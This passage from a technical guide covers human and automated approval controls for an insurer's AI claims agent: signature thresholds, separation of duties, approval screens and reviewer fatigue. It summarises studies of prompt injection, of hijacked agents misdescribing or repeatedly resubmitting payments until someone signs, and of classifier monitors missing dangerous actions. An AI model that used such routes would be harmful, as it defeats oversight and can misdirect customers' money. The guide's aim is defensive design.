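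An extra 53 milliseconds per tool call would add about two seconds to a task with 40 calls. That delay is a poor reason to skip a check on a payment, though speed may matter for an agent that reads thousands of records.

### Tests before release

The insurer should run these tests on a copy of the complete system, with the agent's real permissions:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Search the agent's host for credentials, and try to connect directly to the bank and the claims database | No usable credential and no connection |
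| Use the agent's login to edit the allowlist, the register of approvers and the payment service's code | Every attempt fails |
| Change each field of a signed call, one at a time | Every changed call fails |
| Send a valid token to a second payment system | Refusal |
| Withdraw an approval while its call is waiting | No payment |
| Stop the policy service, the database and the bank connection at each step | At most one payment, and none without a completed check |
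| Mark a tool that writes data as read-only | No change in the permissions |
| Replay last month's legitimate settlements | Few refusals, each with a known reason |

The last test matters because a system that refuses everything would pass most of the others. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always omit the rate of wrongful refusals. They also suggest asking whether any permission depends on the model reporting its intentions truthfully, and expect most companies to fail that test.

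Some routes to the money will appear only after release. Das recommends starting with a single payment route and counting the payments that have no matching authority. The insurer can do this by comparing each day's bank statement with the records from line 20. The agent's own report isn't good enough for this, as the Replit case showed. If the statement shows an agent payment that has no matching record, the agent has another way to reach the money.

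## When must a person sign, and when two?

The payment service won't pay C-1042 until it has the one signature the allowlist requires. Someone at the insurer had to choose how many signatures to require. Each one takes a manager's time and delays a customer's money, but a payment that needs no signature can reach the bank before anyone has looked at it.

### Sorting calls into three groups

The insurer can sort its calls by four properties. The first row below repeats its settlement limits. The other rows are additions it could make, except the €100 debit limit, which it already has.

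| Property | Runs by rule | One signature | Two signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of a settlement | Up to €500, within the daily total | Above €500 | Above €10,000 |
| Payee | Account on file for this claim | First payment to this account | Account changed in the past week |
| Undoing a change to records | Insurer can restore them within an hour | Restoring them takes days | Nobody can restore them |
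| Effect on the customer | Gets what they asked for | Gets less, or pays more than €100 | Loses their insurance cover |

Each property gives a number of signatures, and the call needs the largest of them:

*s* = max(*s*_amount, *s*_payee, *s*_undo, *s*_effect)

C-1042 needs one signature because of its amount. A €300 payment to a garage also needs one if the insurer has never paid that garage before. If the insurer averaged the four numbers instead, a small amount could offset a suspicious payee, and an attacker can easily keep the amount small. Prohibited actions stay blocked no matter how many people sign.

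The third row applies only to records, because the amount limits are already set as if a wrong payment won't be recovered. Debits have a lower limit than settlements, even though the insurer can refund a debit itself, because a wrong debit takes money from a customer rather than the insurer. The customer may miss a rent payment before the refund arrives.

### What the €500 limit costs

A signature is worth its cost if the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time. Let *p* be the share of proposed settlements that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that a reviewer catches, *A* the amount and *r* the cost of one review. If the insurer loses the whole amount of each wrong payment, a signature is worthwhile when

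*p* · *c* · *A* > *r*.

Suppose 1% of settlements are wrong, a manager catches 70% of those, and a five-minute review costs €3.50 at €42 an hour. The break-even settlement amount is then 3.50 / (0.01 × 0.7) = €500.

Now suppose the agent proposes six settlements a day averaging €150, three averaging €350 and two averaging €700. Over 250 working days, three possible limits would have these results:

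| Limit | Unsigned payments per day | Manager's time per year | Cost of that time | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €250 | €900 | 104 hours | €4,375 | €4,088 | €8,463 |
| €500 | €1,950 | 42 hours | €1,750 | €5,925 | €7,675 |
| €1,000 | €3,350 | None | €0 | €8,375 | €8,375 |

The €500 limit is the cheapest, but only by about €700 a year, and this result depends on invented numbers. If only 0.1% of settlements were wrong, the break-even amount would be €5,000. The insurer should measure its own error rate, for example by having someone check a random sample of unsigned payments.

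The €1,000 limit would also require a higher daily total. If the total stayed at €2,000, two or three large payments could use it up, and a manager would have to sign the small ones that followed. Each unsigned payment saves one review whatever its size, so a fixed total saves the most time when it is used for the smallest payments.

Expected losses are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, where the daily total allowed without a signature matters more. Raising that total from €2,000 to €3,350 would let an attacker take about two-thirds more each day.

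The same method gives a limit for the second signature. The first manager misses 30% of wrong settlements. Suppose a second manager starts from scratch, calls the garage, and catches 70% of those. If that takes half an hour, it costs €21, and the break-even amount is 21 / (0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7) = €10,000. This calculation covers only honest mistakes. A second signature also protects against a dishonest manager or a stolen key, which is the older reason for requiring two people.

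### Separation of duties

David Clark and David Wilson set out that reason for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and that bookkeeping had long protected against both by dividing a transaction among several people. In a purchase, for example, one employee authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee who did all four could pay for goods that never existed, but one who did only one of them would need accomplices.

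In Clark and Wilson's model, the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that the list separates duties properly. A person who certifies a program may not run it. So whoever writes the insurer's allowlist shouldn't approve settlements under it. They also suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that would-be accomplices can't count on working together. The approval page could assign each large settlement to two randomly chosen managers.

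A company can separate duties by job, so that handlers never approve anything. This may be impractical in a small office, where a looser rule can let anyone handle some claims and approve others, as long as no one approves a claim they handled. The software then has to record who did what on each claim. In a reply to Clark and Wilson, Nash and Poland described a rule of this kind, used in real commercial practice, that the US government's security criteria of the time couldn't enforce alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules. The co-signed token makes the looser rule easy to check because it names both the handler and the approver.

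Banks call the two roles maker and checker. Kayhan (2024), a fraud risk manager at Citi, explains that the maker creates the request and the checker reviews and approves it. According to Citi's *Dual Approval Fraud Article*, the checker must log in with the same level of authentication as the maker, and a business can require up to nine levels of approval for sensitive payments.

On the Citi platform that the article describes, dual approval is only "highly recommended" for payments but mandatory for changes to users' profiles and permissions. This makes sense, because someone who can create users alone could create a fake checker and approve their own payments. The insurer should likewise require two people for any change to the allowlist, the register of approvers or the account on file for a policyholder.

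Bank supervisors expect this kind of control too. The Basel Committee's guideline *Operational risk* (2026) warns that people with conflicting duties may conceal losses or errors unless the bank has dual controls or other countermeasures. It also lists as a safeguard a policy that staff take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties each year. Somebody else then does the job, which tends to expose any fraud that needs daily attention.

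When an agent prepares a payment, the number of people involved depends on whether someone requested it. For C-1042, the handler `h.brandt` asks for the settlement and the manager `m.keller` signs, so two people are involved. If the agent worked through open claims overnight without a request, `m.keller` would be the only person who had considered the payment. To keep two people involved, the insurer would have to require an extra signature for settlements that no handler requested.

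### What makes two signers independent

Two valid signatures can come from one person. A manager might have an old account and a new one, each with its own passkey, so the register of approvers must link every account to a named person so that each person counts only once. The signers also need separate keys on separate devices, so that stealing one laptop doesn't give a thief both keys.

Neither signer may be the handler who made the request, and neither should be able to reset the other's login or register a new key in the other's name. An IT administrator who can do this for all managers could produce any number of signatures, which is another reason to require two people for changes to the register.

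Independence also affects how many mistakes get through. If two managers each miss 30% of wrong settlements and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If the second manager always follows the first, 30% still get through, and the second signature adds only delay.

A second model is much closer to that last case. Two models given the same forged invoice may both fail to detect the forgery, particularly if they come from the same developer. ToolFence's reviewing model, for example, let some attacks through.

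Another problem with a model's signature is that the private key is on a server, so anyone who controls that server can sign with it. If the same administrator runs the agent and the reviewing model, that person can both request an action and approve it. A model also can't be held responsible for a decision, and it knows only what its software gives it, while a manager can phone the policyholder.

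The Basel Committee defines dual control as two or more separate entities, "usually persons", acting together, which could include machines. An automated check can be a good independent control if it uses different data, such as a bank's service for matching names to account numbers. The insurer can let a second model hold a payment or request another signature, but shouldn't count the model's approval as a signature.

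### Any two of five approvers

If large settlements need the signatures of two particular managers, nobody can pay one while either manager is on holiday. Companies therefore often use *k*-of-*n* approval, in which they authorise a larger group of *n* people and accept signatures from any *k* of them.

The choice of *k* and *n* trades availability against security. Suppose each manager is available 80% of the time, and each manager's key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year:

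| Rule | Enough managers available | Enough keys stolen to forge an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of five people to sign looks like a good choice for settlements above €10,000. But the figures hold only if thefts are independent, and one phishing campaign aimed at the whole claims department could make the real risk much higher.

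Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, gives a precise *k*-of-*n* design for agents. It addresses a different decision from a settlement. Monitoring software finds that an agent's behaviour has drifted too far from its approved baseline and halts it, and the software may not restart the agent by itself. A person has to decide whether the agent may resume, and a signed record called an accountability proof block shows who decided and on what evidence. The version for several signers has four parts:

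APB⁽ᵏ⁾ = (*E*, *D*, Σ, *k*)

*E* is the system's evidence, including the amount of drift, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of what the agent did. *D* is the human decision, with a reason and a scope. Σ is the set of signatures, and *k* is the number required. Each person *j* signs the same data with their own key:

σⱼ = Sign(keyⱼ, canon(*E*) ‖ canon(*D*))

Here "canon" means the canonical form from RFC 8785, which C-1042's token also uses. The verifier accepts the block if it has at least *k* valid signatures, each from a different registered person whose authority had not been revoked, and if the verifier hasn't accepted the identifier before. Someone who holds fewer than *k* keys can't produce a valid block without forging a signature.

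Fernandez tested the code with three registered signers in seven scenarios, each with 1,000 generated events. All 7,000 events gave the expected result. The verifier refused every block with too few signatures, every block that paired a genuine signature with a forged one, and every attempt to count one person twice. These tests show that the code counts signatures correctly, but they involved no human decisions.

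An insurer that adapted the design would have to be careful about three details:

- The signatures don't cover *k*. If the payment service read *k* from the block, an attacker with one stolen key could change a 2 to a 1. The service must take the number from the policy, as the settlement function does.
- The definition for several signers leaves out the freshness check that the single-signer version uses. The insurer would have to keep its expiry time.
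- The formula for a majority, ⌈*n*/2⌉ + 1, is too high when *n* is odd. It requires all three of three signers and four of five, where two and three would be majorities.

C-1042's token has one `approver` field, so it also needs a small change before it can carry two signatures. A token for a €12,000 settlement would have to list both managers. RFC 8785 keeps lists in their original order, so the policy service has to put the two names in a fixed order before anyone signs.

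Fernandez describes the block as a tool for accountability, not access control. A manager with a valid key can sign a bad decision and the block will still verify, so the insurer needs separate rules about what each manager may approve.

### A quorum is not a key threshold

Products described as needing "two of three" may instead use a threshold signature scheme, which splits one private key into shares and requires a set number of them to produce a single signature. The verifier sees one ordinary signature and usually can't tell whose shares produced it. Custodians of digital currencies use this method, often called multi-party computation, so that a thief who breaks into one server doesn't get the whole key.

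Suppose the insurer splits its payment key among three servers and any two can sign. An administrator who runs two of the servers can meet the threshold alone, even if no manager has approved the payment. Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) write in *ChainIT Transaction Truth* that meeting a signing threshold "never substitutes for" authority within the organisation. Their paper promotes their company's product, parts of which are still only proposed, but their point applies to any product.

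Conversely, two directors might approve a €12,000 settlement in a meeting and record it in the minutes, but the payment service would have nothing to verify.

The insurer's quorum rule specifies who may approve, up to what amount, and on whose claims. It may also require one signer from claims and one from finance, which requiring any two signers wouldn't guarantee. If named managers sign separately, the payment service can check all of these conditions. Key shares are still useful for protecting the policy service's own signing key.

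*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes joint approval without a threshold scheme. The first person issues a signed token, and the second person issues another that contains the first token's identifier. A verifier checks that both signatures are valid, that the tokens are linked, and that they belong to the same session. Each person's approval remains a separate record, but the two people don't sign the same data, and no check compares what they approved. The checks could therefore pass even if one manager approved €12,000 for a garage and the other approved a different payment.

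The link is also ambiguous, because HDP uses the same field when a new token replaces an old one. A verifier would need another way to tell a second approval from a replacement. The first version of the protocol also uses the issuer's key for every signature, so if one company server issued both tokens, anyone who stole that server's key could forge both approvals.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules on human review requires a private insurer to get a signature for a €4,800 payment. Most of them protect people from harmful decisions, and they apply more often when an insurer refuses a claim than when it pays one.

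| Rule | What it asks of people | Does it cover the insurer's debits and settlements? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Intervene on request when software alone makes a significant decision | Some of them |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk AI system | No, because claims settlement isn't on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | No, only remote biometric identification |
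| California, SB 1120 | A licensed clinician decides whether to deny care as medically unnecessary | No |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director reviews each such denial individually | No |
| Basel Committee | Separate conflicting duties or use dual controls | No, only banks |
| EU insurance supervisor EIOPA, 2025 opinion on AI | Oversee AI in proportion to its risk | Yes, but it sets no number of signatures |
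| US brokers' regulator FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Consider where agents need human approval | No, only US brokers |

The high-risk systems covered by Article 14 include those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the duties for these systems don't yet apply. The article requires effective oversight of them, but not a signature on every action. Its two-person rule is the closest legal parallel to the insurer's rule for amounts above €10,000. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must verify the match separately. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it would be disproportionate.

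GDPR Article 22 is the most relevant to the claims agent. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Health data, which many claim files contain, is subject to tighter limits.

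The article doesn't distinguish between paying and refusing, although a customer who gets the full amount is unlikely to object. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act makes the distinction explicit by permitting fully automated decisions under an insurance contract when they grant the customer's request. A partial payment is different because it also refuses part of the claim. If the policyholder had claimed €6,000 for C-1042, a €4,800 settlement would refuse €1,200. A €250 debit could also count as a significant effect if it left someone unable to pay their rent.

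A signature takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the signer has real influence over the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automatically generated credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if managers sign whatever the agent proposes, the proposal could itself count as an automated decision.

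The supervisors' texts are less specific. FINRA's report lists agents that act without human approval as a risk but creates no new duties. The EU's dynamic linking rule, which ties a payment code to an amount and payee, covers how a payer authenticates a payment and doesn't require a second person. The insurer's limits of €500 and €10,000 are therefore its own choice.

### How Allianz divides the work

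In July 2025, the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars, well below €500, for food that spoils during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, describes seven agents with separate tasks, such as checking the policy, comparing the claim with weather records, looking for fraud and calculating the payout. The last agent summarises the others' work for a claims professional, who makes the payment decision, and an Allianz executive said that payout decisions are "never automated" by design.

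Allianz says its agents take a claim from filing to human review in less than five minutes, and that processing, which used to take several days, now takes a day or less. It has published no independent check of these figures. Most of the saving evidently came from automating the steps before the decision.

Under the invented costs above, a signature on such a small claim would cost more than it saved. Allianz gives other reasons for keeping a person involved, including fairness and customers' trust. A practical reason is that a storm can bring thousands of similar claims at once, so a single fault in the agents could affect all of them.

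Allianz doesn't apply this rule to all its claims. Its March 2026 article *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that software handled 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025 without human involvement. The software sends uncertain cases to a person. The article also says that experienced handlers review potential rejections in the Australian system, but it doesn't repeat the statement that a person decides every payout.

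## What must the approver see, and does approval catch errors?

When `m.keller` signs C-1042, the payment service can verify that the manager's key signed that exact call, but not whether the manager read the amount. The signature prevents a wrong payment only if the approval page displays the right facts and the manager uses them.

### A screen built from the call

Security engineers call the first condition "what you see is what you sign". The screen has to match what the signature covers, and an attacker who can control what the screen shows can break that match. Many agent systems make this easy because the model describes its own action to the approver. A hijacked agent could describe a payment to an attacker as a routine settlement, and the manager would be deciding based on that description.

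For C-1042, trusted code in the policy service should build the page from the same token whose digest the manager's passkey signs. The agent can add an explanation, but the page has to mark it as unverified. The screen could look like this:

```
APPROVE A PAYMENT                              1 signature needed

For the request "Settle C-1042", made by h.brandt today at 14:05 UTC, the approval screen could show a payment of €4,800.00 to A. Lindner, the policyholder, at account DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00. It would identify the source of the account details as the policy record, last changed on 12 March 2021. It would also show that the claim was assessed at €4,800.00 and is not in dispute, that nothing has been paid on it so far, and that this payment would bring the total to €4,800.00. Finally, it would warn that the insurer can't recall a completed transfer and that recovery depends on the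 recipient and their bank.

UNVERIFIED, written by the agent:
"The repair invoice matches the assessment."

[ Refuse ]     [ Ask the handler ]     [ Approve €4,800.00 ]
```

The amount and account number come from the token. Code looks up the name, the claim's status and the earlier payments in the insurer's records. The "No undo" text is a fixed warning that a person wrote for `settle_claim`. The page quotes the handler's request word for word so the manager can compare the payment with it.

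For a payment to a garage, the source line might read "Repair invoice, received by email on 2 October. First payment to this account." That would give the manager a reason to phone the garage, using a number from the insurer's own register instead of the one on the invoice.

The signed call includes the account number but not some of the other lines on the screen, such as the statement about where that number came from. If the insurer wants to prove later what the screen showed, the policy service can store the screen's text and add its digest to the token.

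### The combined effect of several calls

An approval screen can describe the next call accurately without showing what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so an approver would need to see the file's history to spot the problem.

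Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), summarizes that history in one statement above the buttons, which says that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen also quotes the user's restriction and lists the exact transfer. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the transfer with the restriction.

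Separate software records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files it made from which others. If the agent writes a file *z*′ after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits all of their ancestors:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

This is deliberately cautious, since the new file may contain nothing from some of those inputs.

The team compared four screens by testing each on 20 unpaid volunteers from social media. Each of the 80 volunteers decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, for 960 decisions in all.

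| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a log of events in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| CCL, with the same facts as the log | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

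Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with CCL than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers also answered more comprehension questions correctly with CCL (81.7% against 76.7%), but that interval includes no difference too. They found both detailed screens much more work than the short description.

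CCL didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on several linked steps. They approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests whichever screen they used. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to explain a chain through several files. They didn't preregister the analysis. Also, half the requests were harmful, so the volunteers probably looked harder for problems than a manager would on an ordinary day.

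The tracking software can't help a reviewer with a consequence it fails to detect. In a separate test without people, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported incomplete evidence for six. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block calls by itself, two small models carried out harmful actions in 13 of 240 attacked runs, compared with 110 without blocking. The models completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with blocking and 214 without it. When some events were missing from the record, the software detected fewer violations and blocked much more legitimate work.

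These results support having code block the errors it can detect and sending people the cases where evidence is missing. They also show why the approval screen for C-1042 needs the "Paid so far" line. Suppose another manager had already approved €1,900 to the garage for the same repair. The €4,800 payment would look normal by itself, but the screen would show a total of €6,700 on a claim assessed at €4,800.

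### How often people approve, and how often they should

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic had reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove reviewers are careless, because most requests are for safe commands. If 1% of the insurer's settlements were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A better test is to give reviewers a request they should refuse.

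Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands at approval, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

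Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to replace most of those prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, habituation explains only part of the decline. Still, earlier research on consent dialogs and security warnings also found that people stop reading messages they see repeatedly.

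Self-reports are consistent with this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents reported taking more care with unexpected requests (63.6%) and with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%). That is somewhat encouraging for payments, which people are likely to regard as risky.

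Some people stop answering approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

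If each of the insurer's managers caught only 13.6% of wrong settlements, requiring a second signature would reduce the share that got through only from about 86% to 75%, even if the managers' mistakes were completely independent.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for most of these prompts. A second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists some exceptions, including agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, which start in Manual mode and ask a person before most actions. If the insurer built its claims agent with the SDK, the insurer would have to turn auto mode on.

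Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the classifier decides. File reads and edits inside the project run without its review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through two stages:

1. A fast check answers only whether to block the action, and leans towards blocking.
2. If it flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

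The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive there.

A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Some actions always need a person's approval, including calls to any tool with an explicit "ask" rule.

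The classifier's miss rate varies greatly with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, deliberately used requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate across its 128 scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the classifier never reviewed.

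| Test | Dangerous actions that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands from the 1,053 testers' sessions | 11% |
| Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic: synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
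| *Measuring the Permission Gate*: ambiguous requests | 81% |

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since measuring it. The 81% comes from cases chosen to be difficult, so it isn't an estimate for everyday use, but a handler who types "settle the outstanding storm claims" is making the same kind of request as in those difficult cases.

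Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, also tested auto mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. The result barely measures the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest models ran without it. The attackers had also optimised their injections against an older model, whereas the Google DeepMind team wrote new ones for each target.

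In the direct comparison, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6%. The classifier therefore seems much better than someone who clicks through dozens of prompts, but the comparison doesn't show that it is better than a manager who spends five minutes on one payment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why a model's verdict isn't a human signature

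Auto mode mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It looks for consent in what the user has written, whereas the manager consents by signing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

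The classifier would also lack information that the manager needs for C-1042. It doesn't receive tool results, so it can't tell whether the agent took the account number from the policy record or from the repair invoice. Anthropic accepts this gap to make the classifier more resistant to injections. Giving the classifier the approval screen would fill the gap, and the facts on a screen can greatly affect a model's decisions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models, and no people, as approvers. A screen built from the call raised the share of harmful requests caught from 0.30 to 0.98, although the models also refused 16% of harmless near misses.

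An automated approver should only add to the manager's review, because even a very accurate model can't take responsibility for the payment. The automated check should run first and be able to stop a payment or show the manager a warning. The warning must be factual, such as "this account differs from the one on the invoice", because a label such as "looks safe" could encourage the manager to stop checking.

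### Fewer requests

Asking people for approval less often should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't necessarily make them stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. In another, a model decided on some actions and referred the rest to participants. The third group first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, such as spending money.

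| How requests reached the person | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model chose | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules chose | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions sent to them for approval. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer excessive actions than the people who decided on every action, but felt just as much in control. They may have assumed that their rules already covered the dangerous actions, but the study can't confirm that.

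One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a serious mistake. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to measure the fatigue of a working day. But the results suggest that people are poor at setting their own limits in advance, so the insurer should set the limits for its managers. The page also shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

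In the insurer's earlier cost example, managers sign about two settlements a day, far fewer than the testers' 50 prompts, but errors are hard to catch because they are rare. If 1% of the 500 settlements signed each year are wrong, all the managers together see a wrong one about every ten weeks. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are this rare.

A hijacked agent could also create extra requests. If a manager refused a payment, the agent could keep resubmitting it with slightly different amounts until somebody signed. The policy service should limit how many requests can wait for one manager, combine repeated requests for the same claim, and suspend the claim after, say, three refusals. These limits have to apply across sessions, or the agent could reset them by starting a new session.

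### Time to review

The €500 limit assumed a five-minute review. The approval page can record how long each review takes, and a manager who signs after four seconds hasn't compared an invoice with an assessment. But a longer review isn't always better. Volunteers using CCL decided about five seconds faster than those using the log and approved fewer harmful requests. A compulsory delay could leave the manager waiting for the button to become active. It is probably better to require a step that uses the evidence, such as opening the assessment or recording the result of a phone call to the garage.

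The token's expiry can also put pressure on the manager. If the policy service issues the token at 14:15 and the manager opens the request at 14:43, only two minutes remain. The service could instead issue the token when the manager opens the request. Managers also need time set aside for approvals, because practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues said time pressure affected how closely they checked an agent's work.

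### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The insurer can't judge its reviewers by the share of decisions they get right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, uses measures that also work for people. A false success is a wrong item that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer rejects. Balanced agreement combines the two rates:

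balanced agreement = ½ [(1 − false success rate) + (1 − false alarm rate)].

The next table applies the error rates from the CCL study to 10,000 settlements, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong payments approved | Correct payments refused | Decisions that are right | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Sees a short description | 55 | 825 | 91.2% | 68.3% |
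| Uses CCL | 24 | About 1,400 | 85.7% | 80.8% |

The reviewer who approves everything makes the most correct decisions but catches no wrong payments. The CCL reviewer stops three quarters of the wrong payments but also sends back about 18 correct ones for each wrong one caught. Most of the customers owed those correct payments would still get their money after a second look, but they would have to wait. The insurer therefore needs to track both the wrong payments approved and the correct payments sent back.

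Measuring the false success rate from real cases would take far too long, because there are only about five wrong settlements a year. The insurer can instead plant errors, as Anthropic did. About once a week, the policy service could send a manager a realistic request with a specific fault, such as an account number that doesn't match the policy record. The token for each test should name an audience that no payment service accepts, so that signing it can't move money.

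If managers approved 5 of 50 planted errors, the estimated false success rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The tests should resemble real frauds and vary from week to week, or managers will learn to recognise them. Managers should know that tests take place, and they have to report a suspicious payment even when they think it's a test. The results are more useful for improving the screen than for punishing individuals, because each manager will see too few tests for a reliable score.

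The measured rate can then replace the assumed 70% in the calculation behind the €500 limit. If managers caught 75.8% of wrong settlements, the rate for the CCL volunteers, a five-minute review would pay for itself above about €460. If they caught 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's study, that threshold would rise to about €2,570.
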